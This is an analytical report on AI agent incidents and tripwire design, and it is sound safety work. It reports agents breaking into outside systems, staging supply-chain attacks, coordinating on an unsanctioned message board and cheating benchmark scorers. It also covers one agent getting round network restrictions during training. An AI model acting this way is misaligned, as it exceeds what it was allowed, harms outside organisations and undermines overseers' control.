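The number of incidents the public hears of depends on how many agents are running, what share of them have the access needed to attack an outsider, what share of those attack, and what share of the attacks are found and published. Only the third factor describes how the agents behave. In an invented example, a company runs 10,000 agents in a year. 1% have the necessary access, 5% of those attack, and the company finds and publishes a fifth of the cases, so the public hears of one incident. The next year the company runs 100,000 agents, gives 5% of them the access, and finds and publishes four-fifths of the cases. The public now hears of 200 incidents, although the share of agents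 with access that attack is still 5%.

The other three factors all changed in 2026. One set of OpenAI experiments in July launched tens of thousands of agents. AISI had routinely given the agents it tested open internet access, with the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block attacks) switched off. It tightened that access after July, so fewer incidents in 2027 could reflect tighter permissions rather than better models. Reporting also changed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covers two testing bodies that disclosed cases on the same day in August. Anthropic is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about model behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when.

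Counts from public databases also depend on what each database treats as one event. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in its July tests, but AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists them all as a single incident. A monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, errs toward overcounting. Its entry *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) treats the launch of a model as an "incident or hazard" while noting that nobody had reported any harm from it.

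### The cases of 2026

The largest case was the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was running agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of those joined the attack. Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had accidentally impossible tasks. The agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

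METR's account has limits. Two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI decided which dates were in scope and could redact non-public information. The team had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The four incidents occurred over seven runs. The models were told in each prompt that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, 15 outside systems installed harmful software that Claude Mythos 5 had published.

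Anthropic first called these cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. It later withdrew that interpretation for Mythos 5. When its researchers reran the model from points in the transcript with stronger signs that the targets were real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

AISI's own case lasted from 25 to 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs, and in 10 of them an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install. The software's human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

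More cases followed. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

In late November an attack disabled many online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes the attack as AI-powered, but TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the government had not said who was behind it. The case belongs in a count of misuse if criminals directed the AI, but if an agent acted against its operators' wishes, it would be among the most harmful cases of the year. It shouldn't go into either count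 until somebody establishes which happened.

### Ten runs out of 122

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. A common way to put an interval round such a proportion is Wilson's formula, in which p is the observed rate, n the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With these figures it gives 4.5% to 14.4%. The 8.2% rate covers hard cybersecurity tasks on two particular networks, with open internet access and classifiers off, so we can't apply it to an office assistant that books travel. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how agents could use the internet.

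The rate also depends on which models AISI happened to run most. All but one of the 10 runs involved Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

If AISI had run all seven models equally often, the same rates would have produced an overall figure of about 3.4%. Pooled rates could therefore rise or fall from one year to the next simply because the choice of models changed.

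Even the intervals are too narrow, because they assume the runs were independent, and one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. If the 122 runs carried only as much information as 40 independent ones, the interval for the pooled rate would widen to about 3% to 21%.

Anthropic's incident rate depends heavily on which transcripts are in the denominator. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, and found six of the seven runs, or about one in 23,500. The wider search in August covered 481 million transcripts of many kinds, which makes the rate for all seven runs about one in 69 million. The smaller denominator is much closer to a count of opportunities, although it probably still includes many runs in which the model had no reason to look outside the test environment.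 AISI's rate of one in 12 comes from conditions in which nearly every run gave the model both a reason and the means to do so.

### From 6.3% to 29.2%

A tester can control the number of opportunities by simulating them, as AISI did after its incident. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. They used an AI model to write 100 scenarios in which an agent faces a difficult cybersecurity challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to have been left on. Other AI models simulated everything the agent interacted with. They ran each scenario five times, with cyber classifiers off.

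GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a complete supply-chain attack on a simulated outsider in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%. Chance doesn't explain the gap, which would be more than four times its standard error even if the five runs of each scenario counted as one observation.

The size of the change depends on the scale used to measure it. The odds of an attack, meaning the chance of an attack divided by the chance of no attack, rose from 0.067 to 0.412. The last column of the table shows what a further change of equal size would produce.

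| Scale | Sol to Astra | Rate after another equal change |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | up 23 | 52% |
| Ratio of rates | 4.6 times | 135%, which is impossible |
| Ratio of odds | 6.1 times | 72% |

None of the three distinguishes a steep curve from a step. If Sol is at 0 and Astra at 1 on some scale of agency, an S-shaped curve whose log-odds rise by 1.81 per unit passes exactly through both results. So does a step that stays at 6.3% up to some point between the models and is 29.2% from there on. The likelihood ratio between the curve and the step is therefore 1. But for a model halfway between Sol and Astra, the curve predicts 14% and the step predicts either 6.3% or 29.2%. For the next model up, at 2 on the scale, the curve predicts 72% and the step 29.2%. A few hundred runs on either of these other models would distinguish the curve from the step.

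GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, but it ran on fewer scenarios. If it had 20 runs, a model with Sol's attack rate would still have shown no attacks 27% of the time. With 50 runs, that chance falls to 4%, and a single step between Sol and Astra starts to look doubtful. These comparisons also assume that the models differ only in their level of agency, but OpenAI may also have changed their training data and methods.

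The 29.2% rate reflects both willingness and skill. Runs often ended with the model stuck creating an account, so a more capable model would score higher without being any more willing. Souly and colleagues therefore report each stage of the attack separately and treat the final rates as lower bounds.

Changing the instructions affected the attack rate more than changing the model from Sol to Astra. In the 10 scenarios where Astra had attacked most often, adding an instruction that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope cut attacks from 26 runs in 50 to 4 in 49. The odds fell twelvefold, twice the change from Sol to Astra. In the same 10 scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs, always got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and took this as approval in 44%. That figure might have been very different if a human had answered "no". Souly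 and colleagues also think that signs of simulation may have driven some of the behaviour.

Other measures moved in the opposite direction. OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in browsing and office work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes an OpenAI result in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% is therefore good evidence about how one company's models respond to one kind of temptation, but poor evidence of a general rise in propensity.

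In December AISI published a capability result that looks even more like a step. Its hardest simulated company network has no planted route in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while Sol never did. AISI had not expected any model released in 2026 to manage it. But the score counts only complete success, and solution time was still improving between the two Astra models. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. We would need to know how far Sol got in its failed runs to tell whether ability jumped before GPT-6 Astra.

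No security staff were watching the network, and a configuration error let the models start further inside it than AISI intended. The result still matters for incidents because an agent that attacks an outsider is now more likely to succeed.

### Small, medium and large events

The severity and order of incidents are better evidence of the shape of R(A) than their number. Gradual onset predicts incidents of gradually increasing severity, with each level of harm giving some warning of the next, while a steep R(A) predicts few signs before a very harmful event.

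Much of what happened in 2026 looks graded in severity. At the lowest level, agents cheat in tests. AISI found that every model it examined for cheating attempted it, and The Decoder lists rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. At the next level, single agents broke into outside systems, from January onwards. Above that, hundreds of agents attacked a company together. None of these events caused harm on the scale feared by people who worry about dangerous agency. Anthropic says its four incidents were worse forms of failings it had already described in its models, such as reckless actions in pursuit of a task, rather than a new kind.

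The levels did not rise together, though. Cheating was flat across three OpenAI models, at 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6%, while complete attacks in AISI's simulation rose from none for the second model to 6.3% for the third. Someone who tracked only small offences such as cheating would have missed this increase. This fits Fogelson and colleagues' point that harm can grow while rates of misbehaviour stay steady.

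One reply is that the events are clustered, so there may be only three or four independent ones, which is few for judging the shape of a curve. The Hugging Face attack and AISI's incident happened within three weeks of each other, and a single partner built all the tests behind Anthropic's four cases. The 700 agents at Hugging Face don't count as 700 separate decisions, because they recruited one another. More than 50 agents had found the message board within a few hours of its first message.

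Recruitment could itself create a threshold, as in nuclear fission. A plan dies out if each agent recruits slightly fewer than one other on average, but it can spread until it runs out of agents if the average is slightly above one. Nobody has measured this average for AI agents, but a small change in how well operators isolate them could turn a minor event into a large one.

Another reply is that many of the events came from faulty tests. Impossible tasks, misleading prompts and an internet connection that should have been off pushed agents towards misconduct, so the timing of the incidents partly reflects when testers made mistakes. I think this weakens the incidents more as a measure of frequency than of severity. Companies will keep making configuration errors, and the harm an agent does when it encounters one depends on what it can and will do. AISI adds that some of its agents misbehaved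 even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

Earlier events may also have gone unnoticed, which could make a gradual rise look sudden. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case, and AISI is auditing its past tests for others. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is somewhat reassuring because it found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. But a search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20, and the designers of this search had the advantage of already knowing what the four looked like.

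The order of disclosure also misled people. When the Hugging Face attack became public, the head of Anthropic's frontier red team told his colleagues to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). But Anthropic's own transcripts already contained the January break-in. AISI's cheating rates also came out after the attack, on 21 July. Newspaper readers therefore learned of the large event before the smaller ones, which had begun months earlier. Anyone who uses severity as evidence should date each event by when it happened, and record separately when somebody found it.

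METR has also proposed that inquiries into incidents routinely ask whether a behaviour appeared suddenly, The Decoder reports. Anthropic's inquiry gives a partial answer. The biased reasoning that let Mythos 5 treat real targets as simulated did not become more common during reinforcement learning, and it has generally declined from one production model to the next, with Mythos 5 as an outlier. This looks more like a fault that was severe in one model than a propensity that switches on at some level of ability, and such a fault is harder to forecast from a trend.

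The 2026 cases are modest evidence against the version of threshold onset in which little happens before disaster. They are weaker evidence on whether R(A) rises steeply at higher values of A, because none of them caused harm on a catastrophic scale. Suppose an attack has to pass three independent barriers, such as a filter, a monitor and a human reviewer. If each stops 90% of attempts, one in 1,000 gets through. If each stops only half, one in eight does. Each barrier then lets through five times the share of attempts it did before, but 125 times as many attacks succeed. AISI says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

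Near misses can warn of rising risk. For each attempt, an investigator can record how many barriers it passed and which one stopped it, then divide the totals by the number of runs that offered the same opportunity. If a filter used to stop agents' attempts and now only a human reviewer does, the risk has grown even if there have still been no harmful incidents.

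## Setting a tripwire and its safety margin

Test scores and near misses protect people only if somebody acts on them in time. A tripwire is a test result, fixed in advance, at which someone must act. Fixing it early matters because the decision to act is harder once a model is ready for release and competitors are close behind.

### What makes a good tripwire

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, treats a tripwire as the first half of an "if-then commitment". If a model has a certain capability, then certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they aren't. For example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must first make sure that customers can't easily get that help. Karnofsky proposes five criteria:

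- **A plausible threat.** Without special protections, wide use of a model with the capability would add to the risks that society already faces.
- **Difficult protections.** If a quick and cheap measure would remove the risk, the developer can simply take it and needs no commitment.
- **Very high damage.** There is a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
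- **A testable description.** The wording is precise enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
- **Nearness.** The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The damage criterion is relevant to the choice between threshold and gradual onset because Karnofsky counts only the damage that would remain after people reacted to the first cases. AI-assisted fraud may fail this test, since early frauds would lead banks to spend more on detection, perhaps before the losses became very large. Tripwires are therefore most useful for harms that give people little chance to learn from small accidents.

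Karnofsky's six candidate tripwires cover chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, persuasion and the automation of AI research. None covers a system pursuing its own goal against its operators' wishes, so anyone worried about dangerous agency has to write that tripwire separately.

Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that somebody could in principle run within a year or so. For weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task that is as difficult as making the weapon. Limit evals are slow and expensive, but they help developers choose which cheaper tests to run. If a cheaper test covers a skill that the limit eval requires, a model that fails the cheaper test should also fail the limit eval. Once a model passes the limit eval, developers have no practical way to show that it lacks the dangerous capability. Karnofsky argues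 that they should then assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

A limit eval for dangerous agency might require a system to copy its own files out of a realistic company network while security staff look for intruders. The UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network comes fairly close, but nobody was defending it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body, describes a useful test that takes fewer resources, called a bottleneck assessment. Experts name a skill that the harm requires, and testers check whether the model has it. This suits cases where the model is one step short of being dangerous, because the test can raise the alarm while the success rate on the whole task is still zero. It gives false reassurance if the model can cause the harm without that skill, in a way the experts didn't consider.

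### How far below the danger line

Karnofsky uses "tripwire" for the dangerous capability itself. It helps to call that level the danger line and to set the alarm below it, because testers measure only at intervals. The alarm protects people only if a system can't rise from just below it to the danger line before the next test has taken place and the protections are ready. If the level grows exponentially, the distance needed is

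margin in doublings = (T + P) / D + log₂ E

T is the time between tests, P is the time needed to put protections in place, D is the doubling time, and E is the largest factor by which a reading could be too low. Suppose the level doubles every four months, tests are run every three months, protections take two months, and readings can be too low by up to a factor of two. The margin is then (3 + 2)/4 + log₂ 2 = 2.25 doublings, so the alarm must be set about 4.8 times lower than the danger line.

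If the danger line were a task horizon of 40 hours, the alarm would have to be set at 8.4 hours. In the worst case, a model measured at just under 8.4 hours really has a horizon of nearly 17. Three months later the horizon has reached 28 hours and the alarm goes off. Two months after that, the horizon reaches 40 hours, just as the protections are ready.

The drawback is that the alarm will usually go off early. It could go off nine months before the danger line is reached if the readings are accurate, and 13 months before if they are double the true values. Nothing terrible will happen during those months, so some people will conclude that the tripwire was a mistake.

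Different plans need very different margins:

| Plan | Growth between tests | Growth while protections are built | Measurement error | Total doublings | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 4.8 |
| Tests every month | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 3.4 |
| Tests every three months, development stops at the alarm | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1.75 | 3.4 |
| Tests every three months, level doubles every two months | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 11.3 |
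| Tests on finished models only, each gaining three doublings and held back at the alarm | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Tests on six checkpoints of such a model, training stops at the alarm | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

Promising to stop at the alarm helps as much as testing three times as often. The fourth row shows how quickly a margin goes out of date when progress speeds up.

Assuming a twofold error is optimistic for the strongest models. The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the central estimate, and an error of that size would raise the factor in the first row from 4.8 to about 13. The formula also assumes the danger line is known. If the true line might be at a quarter of the assumed level, the margin needs two more doublings.

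The first four rows assume steady growth. Suppose instead that one generation gains three doublings at once and that the developer, relying on the first row, tests only finished models. If the previous model was just under the alarm and its reading was accurate, it was 2.25 doublings below the danger line. The new model is therefore 0.75 doublings above the line, or 1.7 times the danger level, before anyone has tested it. To allow for such a jump, the alarm would have to be set at one-sixteenth of the danger line. For a 40-hour line, that is two and a half hours, which GPT-5 had already passed in August 2025.

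Testing checkpoints during training is a better solution. If the three doublings build up evenly, six checkpoints leave half a doubling between tests. The alarm can then be set at about 14 hours, provided the developer stops training when it goes off. Going from six checkpoints to sixty would reduce the margin by less than another half-doubling, because the measurement error remains.

Testing at checkpoints has two limits. In the Pythia models, some skills appeared within less than 1% of training, so a gain that depends on one last skill could still fall between two tests. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that developers may learn little from testing an early-stage model before fine-tuning. A low score may only mean that the model can't yet follow the instructions.

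Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels, to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. The company may test more often or move these thresholds if its safety buffer looks too thin. But the framework describes the thresholds as only "marginally earlier" than the critical levels and gives no figures. With quarterly tests and the other assumptions above, a marginal distance would not be enough.

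### Missed alarms and false alarms

Some tripwires depend on how often a model does something, such as disabling a monitor. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the true rate, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be 1%, and ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs. With very few runs, this shortcut sets the limit too high, at 60% instead of 45% for five clean runs.

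An alarm that goes off at the first case creates the opposite problem. Suppose a developer can tolerate a rate of 0.1% but not 1%, and does 300 runs. A model at 1% goes undetected about 5% of the time, which may be acceptable. But a model at 0.1% sets off the alarm about 26% of the time, and if the developer tests six checkpoints at that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 83%. With 1,000 runs per checkpoint and an alarm at the fourth case, the chance of missing a model at 1% falls to about 1%, and the chance of a false alarm at 0.1% falls to about 2% per checkpoint. Someone should still read the record of each case, since one may be alarming enough to justify stopping.

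Elicitation is the prompts, tools, computing time and extra training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. If it is weak, every reading is too low, and more runs can't correct that. If a test brings out some behaviour only a fifth as often as real use would, 300 clean runs leave a real-use rate of 5% plausible, instead of 1%. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check whether a low score reflects a refusal to answer or deliberate underperformance. Google DeepMind gives models extra tools and computing power in its tests, but warns that other people may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than it does.

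The E in the margin formula should therefore cover elicitation as well as chance. If better tools would double a model's task horizon, the margin in the first row of the table rises to 3.25 doublings, or a factor of 9.5.

### Capability tripwires and propensity tripwires

A capability tripwire goes off when a system can do something dangerous, and a propensity tripwire goes off when it tries to do so too often. A propensity tripwire is much easier to reset without removing the danger, although it may seem closer to the harm because a system that never tries to hurt anyone is safe no matter how capable it is.

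Training a model on the scenarios that set off a propensity alarm lowers the rate measured there, but doesn't show how far the improvement extends. Suppose a model attempts sabotage in 5% of runs and succeeds in 40% of its attempts, so that 2% of runs end in harm. Training cuts the attempts to 0.1% of runs in scenarios like the test, but only to 4% in unfamiliar ones. Harm then falls from 2% of runs to 0.04% in the test, but only to 1.6% in unfamiliar scenarios. The model's ability is unchanged, so later training could also bring the attempts back. The blackmail scenario may be a real example, because newer Claude models pass it while agents still misbehave in other simulated workplaces.

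Capability is harder to train away than propensity because developers need most of it. A company that sells programming agents can't remove the skill of finding software flaws without making its product worse. But a capability tripwire also goes off for harmless models, and keeps going off for every later model, however well those models behave. It is reasonable to use capability to decide when protections must be ready, and to use propensity tests on scenarios the developer never trains against to help decide how strong those protections should be.

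Google DeepMind's current framework mixes the two in a riskier way. One of its levels covers a model with enough situational awareness and stealth that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company may still accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities required for significant harm. But behavioural tests are least reliable for such a model, because it may recognise a test and know how to get round oversight. The judgement would need other evidence, such as the model's internal activity or results from weaker models trained in the same way.

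### How company tripwires have worked

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) had two "instrumental reasoning" levels. At the first, a model had enough awareness and stealth to be a possible threat to human control if nobody took extra measures. At the second, the company could not detect or rule out the threat even by monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. Google DeepMind called both levels illustrative, set no rules for accepting the risk, and offered no protection at the second level except further research.

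The April 2026 version drops the second level and keeps the wording of the first almost unchanged, under the name "Stealth and Situational Awareness". It adds that when a model reaches this level, Google DeepMind will periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from sensitive uses inside the company, and add safeguards if that risk is unacceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, calls the level's definition notably vague and says it isn't clear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it. Google DeepMind also promises alert thresholds only for its critical levels, and this isn't one of them, so the tripwire closest to dangerous agency has no stated test or safety margin.

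OpenAI's cybersecurity levels have been tested more severely. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for an unreleased model it had tested for a few days. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, just under seven months after the first High model.

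The tripwire led OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and to begin monitoring every use of the model with tools. But it was triggered when the model was already at or near the danger line, and the protections were not ready. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The High rating had given OpenAI six months' notice, which was either too short or not fully used.

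OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that only a small group of trusted testers would get its strongest cyber capabilities. Reaching the highest level led to stronger protections and restricted access rather than a long halt. This is how an if-then commitment should work if the protections are good enough, but outsiders could not easily judge whether they were. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines these levels. One early critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework's sections on safeguards do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

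Incidents contributed at least as much as thresholds to most of OpenAI's longer pauses. In August, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned run, citing both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after an agent got around network restrictions during training, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Stopping after an incident is useful, but a company that does so is relying on the incident being small.

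OpenAI has since adopted rules that work more like tripwires during training. If its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model also needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. These rules stop work unless someone can justify continuing, so they depend less on setting a capability threshold exactly right.

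Who runs the tests also matters. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report. In November, the company agreed to give four outside organisations access to its systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this can include access to checkpoints, and that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If outsiders can test checkpoints while training continues, they could shorten the interval between tests and check the company's own results.

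A commitment can weaken before anyone tests it, as Anthropic's did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published plans and risk reports. Outsiders may learn more from these than from the old policy, but publishing them doesn't stop the level from rising while the company builds its protections. In the example with quarterly tests, losing the promise to stop raises the necessary margin from a factor of 3.4 to 4.8.

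Anthropic can still choose to slow down. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company later delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it described as independent of any safety incidents. At a four-month doubling time, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. But nobody can count on another such delay, because the company is free not to repeat it.

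### Is a fixed line arbitrary?

A tripwire can be useful even if risk rises by degrees. A model just below the line is then almost as dangerous as one just above it, so treating them very differently can look arbitrary. A speed limit is arbitrary in the same way, since nothing special happens to a car at 50 kilometres an hour, yet a known number lets drivers plan and lets the police act without arguing over every journey. Karnofsky likewise offers his figures as examples that each actor can adjust to its own tolerance for risk.

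A line also prevents slow drift. The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers may clear a new model by comparing it with an older one they already judged safe. If each new model is 25% riskier than the last and reviewers accept that difference each time, then after ten new models the risk is more than nine times the original, though reviewers never approved an increase that large.

Slightly misplacing the tripwire matters least when risk rises gradually. On the shallow S-shaped curve introduced earlier (k = 0.1), moving the tripwire from ten points below the midpoint to seven raises the accepted risk from 27% to 33%. On the steep curve (k = 1), moving it from five points below the midpoint to two raises the accepted risk from 0.7% to 12%. The exact position matters much more on the steep curve, but it is also harder to call it arbitrary, because the tripwire is close to a real boundary.

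Gradual risk better supports setting several tripwires, each with stronger protections than the last. Google DeepMind's tracked and critical levels and OpenAI's High and Critical levels follow this pattern. The disadvantage is that each step may seem too small to justify an expensive response.

A tripwire is a weak commitment if the company that set it can move it, particularly when competitors haven't accepted the same one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed limits on capability as part of shared industry standards, which would reduce the disadvantage to more careful companies. InfoCom reports that they would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity changes smoothly during training, which makes it a convenient early warning. But OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't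 capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more dangerous without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone.

Any tripwire will need revision as the evidence improves. Google DeepMind allows itself to update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible after a false alarm, but a company under commercial pressure would also want to do it after a real one. One safeguard would be to let a developer tighten a tripwire immediately but loosen it only for the next generation of models, after outsiders have seen the reasons. The model that set off the alarm would then never face a looser rule than the one in force when its training began.

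## Deciding how far each observation should move research priorities

Developers use tripwires to decide when to stop. Researchers and funders decide more slowly, choosing which safety work to pay for in the years before any tripwire goes off. The best choice depends partly on whether dangerous agency will arrive at a threshold or gradually, so evidence about onset can change that choice. But most single observations don't shift their estimate far enough to make a different plan better.

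### Which work pays under which view

If dangerous agency appears at a threshold, the most valuable work is preparation that has to succeed the first time. Security engineers would protect a model's files from the model itself, companies would rehearse shutting down thousands of agents at once, and alignment researchers would look for training methods that work without earlier failures to learn from. Researchers would also learn less from weaker systems, which may be harmless only because they lack an ability that their successors will have.

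If onset is gradual, it is more useful to work iteratively, by studying the failures of current systems, fixing them, and checking whether each fix still works on the next model. Some preparation for far more capable systems would be wasted, because researchers would be guessing at problems they could observe a year or two later.

Some work is useful whether dangerous agency begins at a threshold or gradually. A test environment that stays isolated despite configuration mistakes would have prevented several of the intrusions of 2026, and it would matter even more with a more capable agent inside. The same goes for monitoring and for tests at checkpoints during training. It makes sense to fund this work first and to debate onset only when dividing the remaining money.

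### A research plan that assumes continuity

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out a Google DeepMind research plan that openly depends on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps while computing power, data and research effort rise gradually. If this holds, the company can test its methods on each generation of models and discover its mistakes as it goes. It can prepare for the next few steps in scale and leave far more capable systems for later.

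The plan allows for sudden gains that aren't too large, too frequent or too general. A gain is too large if it takes a model from completely incapable of a task to reliably capable in one step. If the gain is confined to one skill, Shah and colleagues expect the model's weaknesses in other skills to limit the harm.

Shah and colleagues' evidence comes mainly from scores averaged over many tasks. Owen, whose study they cite, predicted average benchmark results for models trained with ten times as much computation, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. Single tasks are harder to predict, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of a model going from chance to above 90%. Their two examples are GPT-3 on maths word problems and GPT-4 on a test chosen for its unusual scaling, and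 both involved roughly a tenfold increase in computation or more.

This is good evidence against large jumps in general ability, but weak evidence about whether risk rises steeply. Shah and colleagues argue that a moderate jump is tolerable because the harms they fear require complex plans, which require reliable performance. But the 50-step task showed that this protection disappears over the last few percentage points of reliability. Shah and colleagues call threshold effects the most compelling argument for future jumps, but expect them to matter little because other technologies also have threshold effects and discontinuous progress is still rare. That reasoning doesn't address whether harm could rise suddenly while progress stays gradual.

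The condition about generality has a similar weakness. A jump in one skill is fairly safe if the model still lacks several others, but not if that skill was the last one missing, as in Lermen's argument. GPT-6 Astra could take over AISI's hardest simulated network and GPT-5.6 Sol could not, which may be an example of too large a jump on a single task. Outsiders don't know how much more computation went into Astra, so this result doesn't refute the assumption, but it should prompt Google DeepMind to check it.

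Continuity also means that capability rises smoothly with inputs such as research effort, not with calendar time. Shah and colleagues accept that automated AI research could make progress speed up sharply from one month to the next, because research effort would also increase sharply. AI systems would then have to do much of the safety work too. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper describe a company whose AI can fully replace its staff. The company could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold and perhaps develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Capability would rise smoothly with research effort throughout, but there would still be only months to learn from iterative safety work.

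### The case against waiting for a clear sign

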